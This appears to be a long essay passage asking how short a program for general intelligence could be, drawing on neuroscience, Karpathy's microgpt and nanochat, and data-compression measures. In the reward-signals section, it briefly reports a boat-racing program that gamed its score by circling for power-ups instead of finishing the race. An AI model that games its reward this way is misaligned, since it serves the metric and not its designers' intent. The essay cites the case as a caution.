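Sharing weights also reduces the number of examples the network needs. A fully connected layer that has learned to detect vertical lines in one corner of an image must still learn to detect them in the others. But the advantage depends on the assumptions being true. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, the fully connected layer would learn as well as before, while the convolutional layer would do much worse.

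Some useful assumptions are easy to state but probably take far more than five lines of code. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a 2025 interview with Patel, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone mentions a project based on Doris Tsao's research. It aims to build vision systems that need less training because their design assumes that objects are bounded by surfaces and can hide one another.

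### What animals and babies start with

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. In this account, animals are born with highly structured wiring that lets them learn very quickly, whereas artificial networks need enormous numbers of labelled examples. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Why AI needs a genome* mentions an image classifier that learned from 10 million labelled pictures. A child would have to ask what something was every second, eight hours a day, for almost a year to collect as many labels.

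The comparison isn't entirely fair to the networks. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (2024) points out that most networks have no body and receive whatever data researchers give them, while animals move around and choose what to look at.

Zador's best examples of inborn skill are insects, but such skills are not general intelligence, and Zador estimates that people spend at least ten times as long learning as other animals do. The more relevant claim is that innate wiring speeds up learning. Nikhil Bhattasali, a student in Zador's laboratory, gave a simulated worm about two dozen neurons wired like those of *C. elegans*, and it learned swimming much faster than it did without this wiring. But that wiring evolved for moving a worm's body, so the result doesn't show that innate structure helps with unfamiliar tasks. In the laboratory's genomic-bottleneck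 experiments, networks with innate skill mostly learned no faster.

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposes that human babies have several systems of core knowledge about objects, places, numbers, shapes, agents and social partners. The system for objects, for example, includes the assumptions that they hold together, move along continuous paths and affect one another only on contact. Some evidence comes from babies a few days old. After hearing sequences of either 4 or 12 sounds, they looked longer at pictures with the matching number of shapes.

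Other parts of core knowledge appear later. Four-month-olds treat a rod that moves behind a block as a single object, but newborns seem to see two separate pieces. Babies might learn this, or the ability might mature without learning.

A few simple cues can also take the place of knowledge. Marblestone's essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, in the magazine *Asterisk*, describes a model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published in 2012. It learns about hands and eyes in three steps:

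1. An innate detector notices when one thing makes another move, and labels the cause as a hand.
2. The learner uses these labels to find out what hands look like.
3. An innate face detector draws its attention to eyes. By assuming that eyes tend to look towards hands, the learner works out how to tell where someone is looking.

A child who can follow another person's gaze can learn from what that person attends to. The genome would need to supply only the two detectors and the assumption about gaze, not a description of a hand.

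### Whether newborn behaviour comes from the cortex

If newborns' abilities come from the cortex, the cortex must contain inherited knowledge as well as a learning rule. If they come from the brainstem, as Blumberg and Adolph argue for most movements, the cortex may need little more than a learning rule.

Babies with hydranencephaly, who are missing most of the cortex, support the brainstem explanation. They can suck, cry, sleep and wake much like other newborns, and doctors sometimes notice nothing wrong for weeks. John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 that the brainstem makes newborns look at faces, and that the cortex learns from what they then see. Newborns turn further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one, and this tendency fades in the second month. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues later raised monkeys without letting them see any faces, and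 the monkeys did not develop the usual face areas in the cortex.

There is evidence on the other side too. In 2019, Marco Buiatti and colleagues found that the cortex of babies one to four days old responded more strongly to face-like patterns than to the same patterns upside down. But those babies had already seen faces, and a response in the cortex doesn't show that the cortex controls what a baby does.

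*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (Byrnes, 2026) lists people who would probably deny that the cortex learns from scratch, such as Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby, and those who speak of "evolutionary pretraining", which likens a newborn's cortex to a network that engineers have already trained on something else. The evidence from newborns counts against the cortex producing useful behaviour at birth, but it is weaker evidence against inherited structure that becomes useful months later.

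### How a crude signal could train a sophisticated learner

Marblestone co-wrote the 2014 paper that listed ten computations the cortex might perform. He now thinks the cortex could be a very general prediction engine, in which each area learns to predict any part of its input from any other part. In the interview with Patel, he suggests that evolution may have put much of the brain's complexity into the signals that train it. AI researchers usually prefer a mathematically simple objective, such as predicting the next word, but evolution may have produced many, for different brain areas and stages of development. Marblestone compares these objectives to "a lot of Python code".

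Survival and reproduction are poor training signals, because an animal that learned only from failing at them would learn too late. The *Asterisk* essay therefore argues that evolution probably added intermediate rewards, such as those for warmth, play and exploration. With different rewards, species can learn different things using similar learning machinery. Young squirrels might find acorns rewarding, and beavers might enjoy picking up sticks.

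One difficulty is that the genome can't contain signals for things our ancestors never met. Marblestone relies here on a proposal by Byrnes, which he explains using a spider:

1. The superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system in the brainstem, detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body, and the person flinches.
2. Another group of neurons learns to predict the flinch from whatever is active in the cortex just before it.
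3. The learned concept of a spider turns out to be a good predictor, so the words "there's a spider on your back" can now cause alarm.

The genome only has to supply a crude detector and a way to learn predictions, and the same prediction method can work for every signal. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of signals.

Some animals have specialised training signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, in different parts of the fly's learning centre. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note is closer to or further from the song the bird is trying to copy. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. These findings fit the proposal, but Marblestone acknowledges that nobody has worked out its biological or computational details.

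Patel thought this might explain how a small genome can build an intelligent brain. He said that a reward function in Python is "literally a line", so a thousand of them would take up little space. But a fair count also includes the code that recognises, for example, a small, dark, fast-moving object. Marblestone agreed that the innate part of the brain needs its own systems for vision, hearing, touch and navigation. He expected much of the brain's share of the genome to go into wiring them, though he did not know how much.

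### What the cell atlases show

Marblestone expects innate circuits to need many cell types. If one particular neuron has to connect to another without learning, the two must carry molecules that let them recognise each other. A learning network can repeat the same few cell types, much as the code for an eight-layer network is hardly longer than that for a three-layer one.

Neuroscientists can now check this by grouping cells according to which genes are active. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sorted about 4 million cells from mouse brains into 5,322 types. These are their main groups of neurons, with some types appearing in two rows:

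| Neurons | Types |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and nearby areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and nearby areas | 1,051 |
| Neurons of the hypothalamus and part of the amygdala | 1,404 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) found 4,998 cell types using different methods. Diversity was greatest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and two parts of the hindbrain. Human brains seem similar in this respect. According to *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain*, an unusually varied group called splatter neurons is most common in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain, and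 rarest in the part of the brain that includes the cortex.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, conclude that the learning parts of the brain grow by copying a few modules, while the innate parts grow by adding new cell types. The counts are good evidence of a difference between the two, but this interpretation isn't independent support for Byrnes, because Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring it. Yao and colleagues also found that the many cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain resemble one another more closely than those in the cortex do. A single area of the cortex contains more cell types than many of the small clusters of neurons beneath it.

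We also can't tell from cell types how much of their diversity serves learning. The circuit that controls swallowing has to time dozens of muscles and adjust to breathing, but it needn't train the cortex. Other groups of cells seem to provide drives. In rodents, stimulating particular groups produces thirst, itching, nausea or a state like loneliness.

To estimate roughly how much code the wiring might need, suppose the genome listed 20 types of partner for each type of neuron. Naming one of 5,322 types takes 13 bits, so each list would take 260 bits. The 3,875 types in the last three rows of the table would need about a million bits, or 12,600 lines of code. The 1,568 types in the first two rows would need 5,100 lines. Twenty is a guess, and similar types probably share much of their wiring, so the true figures could be far lower. If they are not, though, even the learning parts are too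 long for a 5,000-line program unless some of their cell types are incidental to general intelligence.

### Which signals general intelligence needs

An agent needs some reward signal. Byrnes observes that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games by trial and error, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. But an agent can become highly skilled with one simple signal. AlphaZero learned all its chess strategy from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

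Animals may need so many more signals because, as Chen and Macosko point out, they can't start again after a fatal mistake. A program can lose a million games and keep learning. Pain and nausea steer an animal away from dangers it might not survive learning about by trial and error, so a machine that practises in simulation could probably do without them. People with certain mutations in the SCN9A gene feel no pain and often injure themselves badly, but they typically have normal intelligence.

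Signals that direct learning are harder to dismiss. Some form of curiosity may be necessary, but the code for it can be short. Schmidhuber's version rewards a learner for every bit it saves by compressing its past experience better. An interest in faces and voices matters to children because without it they would miss much of what other people could teach them. Engineers can give a machine recordings of what people say and do even if it lacks that interest.

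Marblestone and Patel suspect that evolved signals help explain why people learn so much from so little data. If they are right, a machine without these signals would need more data or computing power. This is compatible with Thesis 2 as long as the amounts remain practical, but nobody has measured how much a full set of human-like signals would reduce them.

Some reward signals may affect a machine's behaviour more than its capability. Byrnes traces compassion and a sense of justice to innate drives, and warns that a brain-like AI with the wrong reward code would be indifferent to human welfare. Chen and Macosko mention a program that learned to play a boat-racing game but drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race, because that earned more points. It was skilful at something its designers didn't want. Code that only gives a machine better motives therefore doesn't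 count towards the length of the core algorithm, although leaving it out could be disastrous.

### Whether reward signals belong in the line count

Innate material belongs in the count if somebody has to write it before learning starts and the system could not become generally intelligent without it. The few lines for convolution count in a system that needs them, and so would core knowledge that a programmer had to write by hand. For reward signals, the answer depends on where they come from and what they do:

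| Signal | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| A reward for learning to predict better | Yes, if the system needs it |
| Hunger, itching or nausea | No, because they serve the body |
| A score that a game already displays | No, because it is part of the data |
| A scoring program that someone writes for one training task | Yes, if the system needs that training |
| Praise and correction from people | No, but the code that learns from them does |

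Praise and correction could replace a large amount of handwritten code. When engineers train a language model to be helpful, they often ask people which of two answers is better, train a second network to predict these preferences, and use its predictions as the reward. The reward function may contain billions of weights, but these are learned rather than handwritten. Children also get approval and criticism, so this kind of data is ordinary.

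Scoring programs are a bigger problem for the compact view. If every new kind of task needed its own handwritten reward, the line count would grow with the number of tasks, even if the learning rule never changed. At 50 lines each, 20 rewards would take up 1,000 lines of a 5,000-line program, and 100 would fill it.

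## What the code of language models shows

A language model is first trained only to predict the next piece of a text, and the program that trains it can be very short. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a 200-line example in February 2026, after about ten years of trying to reduce language models to their essentials. He explains the whole program in *microgpt*. It uses only Python's standard library to train a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, and generate text with it.

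### The parts of a 200-line language model

| Part | Lines of code | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 7 | Loads a file of 32,033 first names |
| Tokenizer | 4 | Gives each letter a number |
| Automatic differentiation | 38 | Calculates how each weight affects the error |
| Weights | 16 | Creates 4,192 random numbers |
| Transformer | 44 | Predicts the next letter from the letters so far |
| Optimiser | 11 | Adjusts the weights |
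| Training loop | 16 | Repeats the process 1,000 times, with one name each time |
| Text generation | 14 | Produces new names |

Comments, blank lines and imports make up the other 50 lines.

The tokenizer has 27 symbols, the 26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name. For each symbol, the transformer works through these steps:

1. Look up 16 numbers that stand for the symbol and 16 that stand for its position, and add the two lists.
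2. Multiply the result by three grids of weights to get a query q, a key k and a value v. Roughly, the query describes what to look for among the earlier letters, the key describes what this letter has to offer, and the value is what it passes on.
3. Compare the query with the key of every symbol so far, and mix their values according to how well they match. This step is called attention.
4. Pass the mixture through two ordinary layers, which widen it to 64 numbers and then narrow it to 16 again.
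5. Convert the result into 27 probabilities, one for each possible next symbol.

In step 3, the share of symbol t in the mixture is

α_t = exp(q · k_t / √d) / Σ_s exp(q · k_s / √d),

where d is the length of the lists and s runs over every symbol so far. The program does this four times side by side, each time with lists of four numbers.

The error for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct symbol. To reduce the error, the program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it. The program records the rate of change for every basic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and multiplies these rates along each path from the error back to the weights. For example, if L = a·b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3, raising a by 0.001 raises the first term by 0.003 and the second by 0.001, so the rate for a is 4. The rate for b is 2. The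 same 38 lines work for any formula built from the program's few basic operations.

The optimiser, a standard method called Adam, keeps a running average of each weight's recent rates and another of their squares. It uses both to calculate how far to move the weight.

Before training, the average error is about 3.3, which is what guessing evenly among 27 symbols would give. After 1,000 training steps, which take about a minute on a laptop, the error falls to about 2.37, equivalent to guessing evenly among 11 symbols. The program then produces names such as "kamon", "karai" and "vialan".

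Nothing in the transformer or the training loop is specific to names, so the same code can train on a list of cities or short poems instead. The program may not be the shortest possible. *The Illustrated MicroGPT* quotes Karpathy on cutting it from 243 lines to 200 after finding a simpler way to write the differentiation.

### Is everything else efficiency?

Karpathy says that the file contains the full algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency". That efficiency makes large models practical to train. At ten million additions and multiplications a second, plain Python would need 10^19 seconds for a training run of 10^26 operations. That is about 300 billion years, more than 20 times the age of the universe. GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations, would have needed about 60 billion years. The assumed speed is generous, since microgpt manages roughly three million operations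 a second.

A company with 25,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would do 10^19 operations a second in total and finish the larger run in about four months. Almost all of this trillionfold improvement comes from doing the same arithmetic faster and in parallel, so the code behind it belongs under computing power rather than the core algorithm.

However, some of what Karpathy calls efficiency changes the arithmetic itself. Before transformers, language models mostly used long short-term memory networks. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), transformers need much less computing for the same result, and their advantage grows with model size. If that is "just efficiency", so is every improvement on AIXItl, Hutter's computable agent, which is general but hopelessly slow. Thesis 2 is that a short program suffices with practical resources,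 so any idea that avoids an impractical number of operations must count towards the program's length.

### What a leading model adds

Karpathy lists what separates microgpt from a production model, and Byrnes gives a similar list. Their items sort roughly as follows:

| Addition | Kind | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training on thousands of chips | Efficiency | The chips share the same calculation |
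| Less precise numbers and faster chip code | Efficiency | Each operation costs less |
| Tokens that stand for pieces of words | New algorithm | The vocabulary grows to about 100,000 |
| Changes to the transformer | New algorithm | For example, only part of the network runs for each token |
| Methods for handling long texts | New algorithm and efficiency | The model can use much more text at once |
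| Selecting and mixing web pages, books and code | Data | The model learns from trillions of tokens |
| Training on curated conversations | Data | The same code runs on different documents |
| Reinforcement learning | New algorithm and data | The model learns from scores for its own answers |
| Tools, such as a program that runs code | New algorithm and existing software | The model acts and reads the results |

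Karpathy says that none of the additions alters the core algorithm, which is a fair description of most of the table. Byrnes cites experiments in which five changes to the transformer, its tokenizer and its training schedule together reduced the computing needed by a factor of less than 1.5. A model without them would need slightly more computing but would be no less general.

Reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss. In ordinary training, the program lowers

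−(1/n) Σ ln p(token)

for a text of n tokens that somebody else wrote. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model writes the text, something scores it, and the program lowers

−r · (1/n) Σ ln p(token),

where r is the score minus the average score for similar attempts. Good answers become more likely and bad ones less likely. Karpathy is right that the model is still training on documents, but they are now documents that it produced itself.

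Byrnes puts reinforcement learning and tools in a separate category because their effects are hard to express as gains in efficiency. A commenter on the first version of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that they can be expressed that way, since a small model trained with reinforcement learning matches a larger one trained without it. The same commenter credited reinforcement learning with advanced mathematics, programming and the use of tools, which were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. If that is right, reinforcement learning does more than improve efficiency, and its code should be included in the line count.

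The formula needs only a few extra lines, because microgpt can already generate text, but the programs that produce the scores could need many more. In mathematics, a single proof checker can score an attempt at any theorem, but there is no equivalent program for running a business.

The count should also include the settings. Karpathy warns that the wrong learning rate or schedule can waste millions of dollars of computing in a large run, so companies do many smaller experiments first. But 50 settings of 16 bits each add only 800 bits, or ten lines at the compressed rate of 80 bits per line.

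All the new algorithms in the table would probably take between a few hundred and a couple of thousand lines if written as plainly as microgpt, not counting the scoring programs. This is a rough estimate, and the leading companies don't publish their full training code, so outsiders can't check how much of it a minimal version would need.

### An intermediate case

Karpathy's nanochat, released in October 2025, is a more realistic test because it produces a model that can hold a simple conversation. It has around 8,000 lines of code, mostly Python with a little Rust, including the tokenizer, several stages of training, the code that runs the finished model and a web page for chatting with it (Willison 2025, *nanochat*). Training a model for four hours on eight rented GPUs costs about $100. When Willison asked one of the resulting models about dogs, its reply included the false statement that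 it was a vet who had worked with more than a thousand of them.

A fair count would include the small part of PyTorch that the program needs and exclude the web page and the code that makes the program run faster. It would therefore be under 8,000 lines, though nobody has worked out by how much.

A later version matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 to train, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down like this:

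| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training text | 8 |

He offers these factors as plausible guesses, not measurements. If they are about right, new learning algorithms account for a fairly small part of the saving.

The next table compares the two programs with a production model. The last column assumes 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, which are round numbers within the ranges Karpathy gives for 2026, and four bytes of text per token. Each weight takes up two bytes in every column.

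| | microgpt | nanochat | Production model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 8 KB | 320 KB | Not public |
| Weights | 8 KB | 1.1 GB | 1 TB |
| Training text | 230 KB | 24 GB | 40 TB |

From microgpt to nanochat, the code grew 40-fold and the weights more than 130,000-fold. Even if a production model had a million lines of training code, or 40 MB, its weights would take up 25,000 times as much space. This pattern fits the compact view, in which nearly all the bulk is in the learned content and the data. But the pattern would look much the same if the core were 50,000 lines long, so it doesn't show whether a few thousand are enough.

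### What these systems can do now

An 8 KB program that generates names is weak evidence about general intelligence. Larger versions of the same design are stronger evidence, because by autumn 2026 they could do original research in mathematics.

In early September, Anthropic finished translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Computational Complexity (2026)*, a blog about theoretical computer science, remarked a week later that this had "hardly caused a stir". In the same month, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

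On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the distribution of prime numbers can differ from a simple estimate. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives its length as 17.4 million lines of Lean. Independent groups confirmed the proof of the original hypothesis the next day. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had reported that the problem was no closer to a solution.

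According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction of the work with Claude, which began in a simpler setting and then moved to one that seemed likely to let two ideas combine. Alpöge credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

The length of the proof does not indicate the length of the program that trained Claude. A short program could in principle find a proof by trying every possible string, but it would take far too long. Training gave Claude a much better way to search, which is stored in its weights.

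### Two readings of the same code

One reading is that a short training program has already produced much of general intelligence. The same few components, trained on enough data, can hold conversations, write software and help prove theorems. Engineers didn't write a separate mechanism for each ability, although Minsky's view would lead us to expect that they'd need to.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) rejects this reading, even though he believes in a short core. He argues that language models lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that companies make up for it with scale and "schlep", meaning large amounts of tedious research and engineering. He expects the real core to come from a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex, and thinks one gaming GPU might be enough to train it.

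Byrnes mainly argues that a system with the core would figure out new kinds of work for itself, as people do. The world's 8 billion people share roughly one brain design, and nobody has to develop a new one when a person wants to take up industrial design. A person can also learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours. Language models, he says, need people to develop and adapt them for each new use, and he doubts that having other AIs do this would be equivalent to a system figuring things out for itself.

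The first commenter on the essay replies that much of a modern language model has a simple core, which a 30-page guide could convey. Developing it still took many years of research. The commenter adds that the brain seems far more complex than a language model.

This disagreement is about which short algorithm is right, so neither answer would count against thesis 2. Combining half of Byrnes's argument with Minsky's position would threaten the compact view. Someone could agree with Byrnes that engineers have to make up for a missing general ability with a great deal of specific work, but add that they always will, because there is no short core to find. The test is whether a model's new abilities come from running the same procedure on more data or from new code for each kind of task. Published programs such as nanochat are evidence for the first, but they are far weaker than the leading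 models, where most of the specific work takes place.

### Byrnes's examples after the Riemann proof

In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why a simple core could exist without anyone having found it. Nobody had won the long-standing million-dollar prize for a proof, but that didn't mean the proof had to be intricate. The example is out of date because a language model has since helped to find a proof. That proof is also very inelegant. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages. A short proof may still exist, and Byrnes's logical point holds, since something short can be hard to find.

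Two of Byrnes's claims about language models have fared worse. He expected them to remain ordinary research aids, like search engines and programming tools, but a language model supplied a crucial step in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for 167 years. He also wrote that learning by imitating human text has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. The proof is well above that ceiling if "knowledge" means known results, but it may not be if the word means known methods, because a model could reach a new theorem by combining familiar techniques better than people do. A comment on his 2026 post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* summarises his argument in similar terms, saying that imitation supplies the methods and reinforcement learning may mainly improve how well the model chooses when to use each one. But if existing methods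 are enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the ceiling leaves room for a great deal of general intelligence.

Byrnes's main test still applies. He says no current AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, written three days after the proof, observes that superhuman research arrived before broad real-world autonomy, even though the companies are training for both. The results in mathematics don't settle the robot example either, since it concerns how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar physical skill.

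The company test is too strict a definition of roughly human-level general intelligence, because almost no individual could pass it. But it tests an ability that ordinary people use on a smaller scale. Someone who opens a shop has to notice what isn't working, change the plan and carry on for years without anyone stepping in to fix things.

microgpt's code contains a possible reason why this is hard for language models. The training loop and the text-generation loop are separate, and the weights stop changing once generation begins. A shopkeeper's brain goes on changing. A language model can keep notes and read them later, which may turn out to be enough. Otherwise, engineers could let the weights change during use by moving a few lines from one loop to the other. The hard part is making sure that what the model learns on Tuesday doesn't damage what it knew on Monday, and nobody can say how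 many lines a complete solution would take.

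## How much of the ability comes from the data

The program that trains a language model may be short, but the model learns from trillions of words written by intelligent people. A critic can therefore object that the model's intelligence comes from those people, not from the program. Similarly, a photocopier can reproduce a page of Einstein, but we can't infer from this how complicated physics is.

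The objection is compatible with thesis 2 (that a short program suffices with practical amounts of data and computing power), because the thesis allows a learner to read existing libraries. But it might weaken the evidence from language models. If these models only reproduce thinking that people have already done, they aren't evidence that a short program can think.

### Sending a text without sending the model

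Prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential" coding, measures how much a model gets from its data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits the method to the statistician Philip Dawid, who developed it in 1984. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a long text in as few bits as possible.

1. Alice sends the training program, including the seed for its random numbers. She and Bob both run it and get identical untrained networks.
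2. The network gives a probability to every possible first token (a word or piece of a word). Alice sends just enough bits to pick out the right one. If the network gave it probability p, this takes about −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and 1/1,024 costs ten.
3. Both train their networks on that token in exactly the same way, so the networks stay identical.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the text ends.

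Bob now has the whole text and a trained network, although Alice never sent him a single weight. If A is the training program, x_t is token t and p_t is the network's prediction just before it sees that token, the total is

L = |A| + Σ_t −log₂ p_t(x_t | x_<t).

*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that this total is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the text, as long as it includes the learner's own length. The sum is also the training error, converted to bits and added up over one pass through the data. The length of the message is therefore the area under the model's loss curve, which plots this error during training.

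DeepMind researchers published a formula for such curves in 2022, and another team later corrected its constants:

loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens read. Dividing the loss by ln 2, or 0.693, converts it to bits. DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and read 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives:

| Tokens read so far | Bits to send the next token |
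|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.27 |
| 10 billion | 3.40 |
| 100 billion | 3.03 |
| 1.4 trillion | 2.85 |

Over the whole text, Alice would send about 510 GB instead of the original 5.6 TB or so. If Bob had had the finished network from the start, she would have sent only 499 GB. The difference, 11 GB, is an estimate of how much information the network learned from the text. Its weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each, so most of that space is redundant or holds random numbers from the start of training.

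The 11 GB figure is rough. The formula describes the final losses of many separate training runs, and the original constants would give 16 GB. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the same kind of estimate but warn that it isn't rigorous. Both totals are upper limits on the shortest possible message, but the difference between them isn't necessarily an upper limit. The paper's stricter method, in which a second network learns from text that the first one generates, typically gives a figure several times smaller.

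A working compressor shows that the idea is practical. In *tufazip*, He (2026) reduced a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105,388,353 bytes with a network that learns while it compresses. The decompressor repeats the same learning, so the compressed file doesn't need to contain the network's 163 million final weights, which would fill 326 MB at two bytes each, about three times the file's size. The file does include the decompressor and 4.33 MB of starting weights that He trained beforehand. According to Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, compression and decompression each take about a week on two Nvidia B200 GPUs.

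### What the bits leave open

The 11 GB of information that Chinchilla took from its training text is 220,000 times the size of a compressed 5,000-line program. So the objection is right that nearly all the information in a trained language model comes from its training text.

Information is different from ability, though, since an encyclopedia contains plenty of information but can't do anything with it. The amount learned from a text also depends on the learner. An ordinary zip program compresses the same billion bytes of Wikipedia to roughly 300 MB, mainly by exploiting repeated strings of characters. He's network compresses them to 105 MB because it uses a better learning procedure and far more computing.

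Predicting a text can also take skills that writing it did not. Finzi and colleagues repeat an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a model that predicts the name on the last page has to work backwards from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested this idea by generating sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities and hiding part of the table from the network. The generating program only had to look up each entry, while the network learned to infer the missing entries from the symbols it had already seen.

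The photocopier is therefore a poor comparison, but a learner may still get an unusual amount of help from text. Finzi and colleagues estimated how much learnable structure there is in web text, chess games and small photographs. Text had the most, while over 99 per cent of the information in the photographs was unpredictable detail. Writers have already sorted the world into objects, causes and reasons, and a learner trained on their text may not be able to do that sorting itself. We can't use prequential coding to find out, because it gives one total for spelling, facts and methods of reasoning.

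### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children learn from far less language than models do. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month. The model figures below come from *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post from June 2026.

| Learner | Words or tokens |
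|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million |
| Twelve-year-old | about 100 million |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million |
| Leading open models in 2026 | 15 to 40 trillion |

The models are trained on at least 150,000 tokens for every word a twelve-year-old has heard. Yet even children at the low end of Frank's range can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Frank suggests three explanations for the gap, which may all be partly true: innate knowledge, the many sights and sounds that accompany the words a child hears, and conversation with other people.

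The LessWrong post argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent more than 15 years learning how objects move. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues disguised objects such as ladders and monsters in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise them. The time people took to finish the game rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. The post also estimates that by the age of twelve, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the largest open text collections contain.

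Byrnes replied in the comments that people who are blind from birth, or both deaf and blind, are basically as intelligent as everyone else. This is a strong argument against the idea that intelligence depends on large amounts of visual data, though blind people still get a lot of data from touch and movement.

The post's other main explanation is size. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times as many as the largest models have weights, and larger networks need less data. But the formula for loss limits how much this can help. When engineers divide their computing power optimally between size and data, an infinitely large network would reach the same loss with fewer tokens by a factor of

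(1 + 0.366/0.348)^(1/0.366) ≈ 7.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel makes the same argument with the original constants and gets a factor of about 10. Both figures are far smaller than 150,000. But the formula only describes networks trained in the usual way. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes that the brain learns efficiently because it combines enormous size with very "hot" training, in which the weights change in large, noisy steps. An artificial version might need little more than different settings, but this is only a proposal.

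Patel's best argument is that models need far more teaching than people do to learn a new skill, even after a basic education. Someone who can already program doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another language, yet AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill. Evolution and childhood can't explain that difference, because by then the model has had its equivalent of both. But models can learn a new notation or a codebase's conventions from a single example, as the LessWrong post points out. They seem to learn faster when the new thing resembles something they know.

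None of this shows that a better learner would need a long program. Even according to the LessWrong post, the code to train an AGI may fit in "a few hundred lines of PyTorch code". The post differs from Byrnes on the computing power needed, with an estimate of at least a thousand times what the best gaming GPU can supply.

### A prize that counts the program

Several tests restrict one ingredient to show how much the others can do. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* restricts the program. Entrants compress the same billion bytes of Wikipedia, and their score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that restores it. The rules forbid outside data and GPUs, and limit each program to 10 GB of memory and about 50 hours on an ordinary laptop. Hutter started the prize in 2006 because he regards good compression as closely related to intelligence.

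The prize page lists a record of 110,793,128 bytes, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set in September 2024. That is about 5 per cent smaller than the best result from 2019. A more recent submission, *cmix-obias*, builds on their program and adds 23,002 bytes of weights trained in advance. The compressor by He beats the record but needs GPUs, so it competes in a separate benchmark without the prize's limits. It was second there in September 2026, and by late November a dozen compressors that combine several methods could beat it.

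The programs are short. In an earlier version of the contest, which used a tenth as much text, the winning decompressor of 2017 was 42,448 bytes, slightly smaller than a compressed program of 5,000 lines. It made up 0.3 per cent of the total size. Almost all the rest was data needed because the program's predictions were wrong or uncertain.

The file also contains roughly as many words as a person hears by adulthood. At six bytes per word, a billion bytes is some 170 million words, including the markup. He's network uses 0.84 bits per character. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that a human reader needs between 0.6 and 1.3 for English. By this measure, a fairly short program given a human amount of text already predicts about as well as people do, although Wikipedia's repetitive markup makes the task easier.

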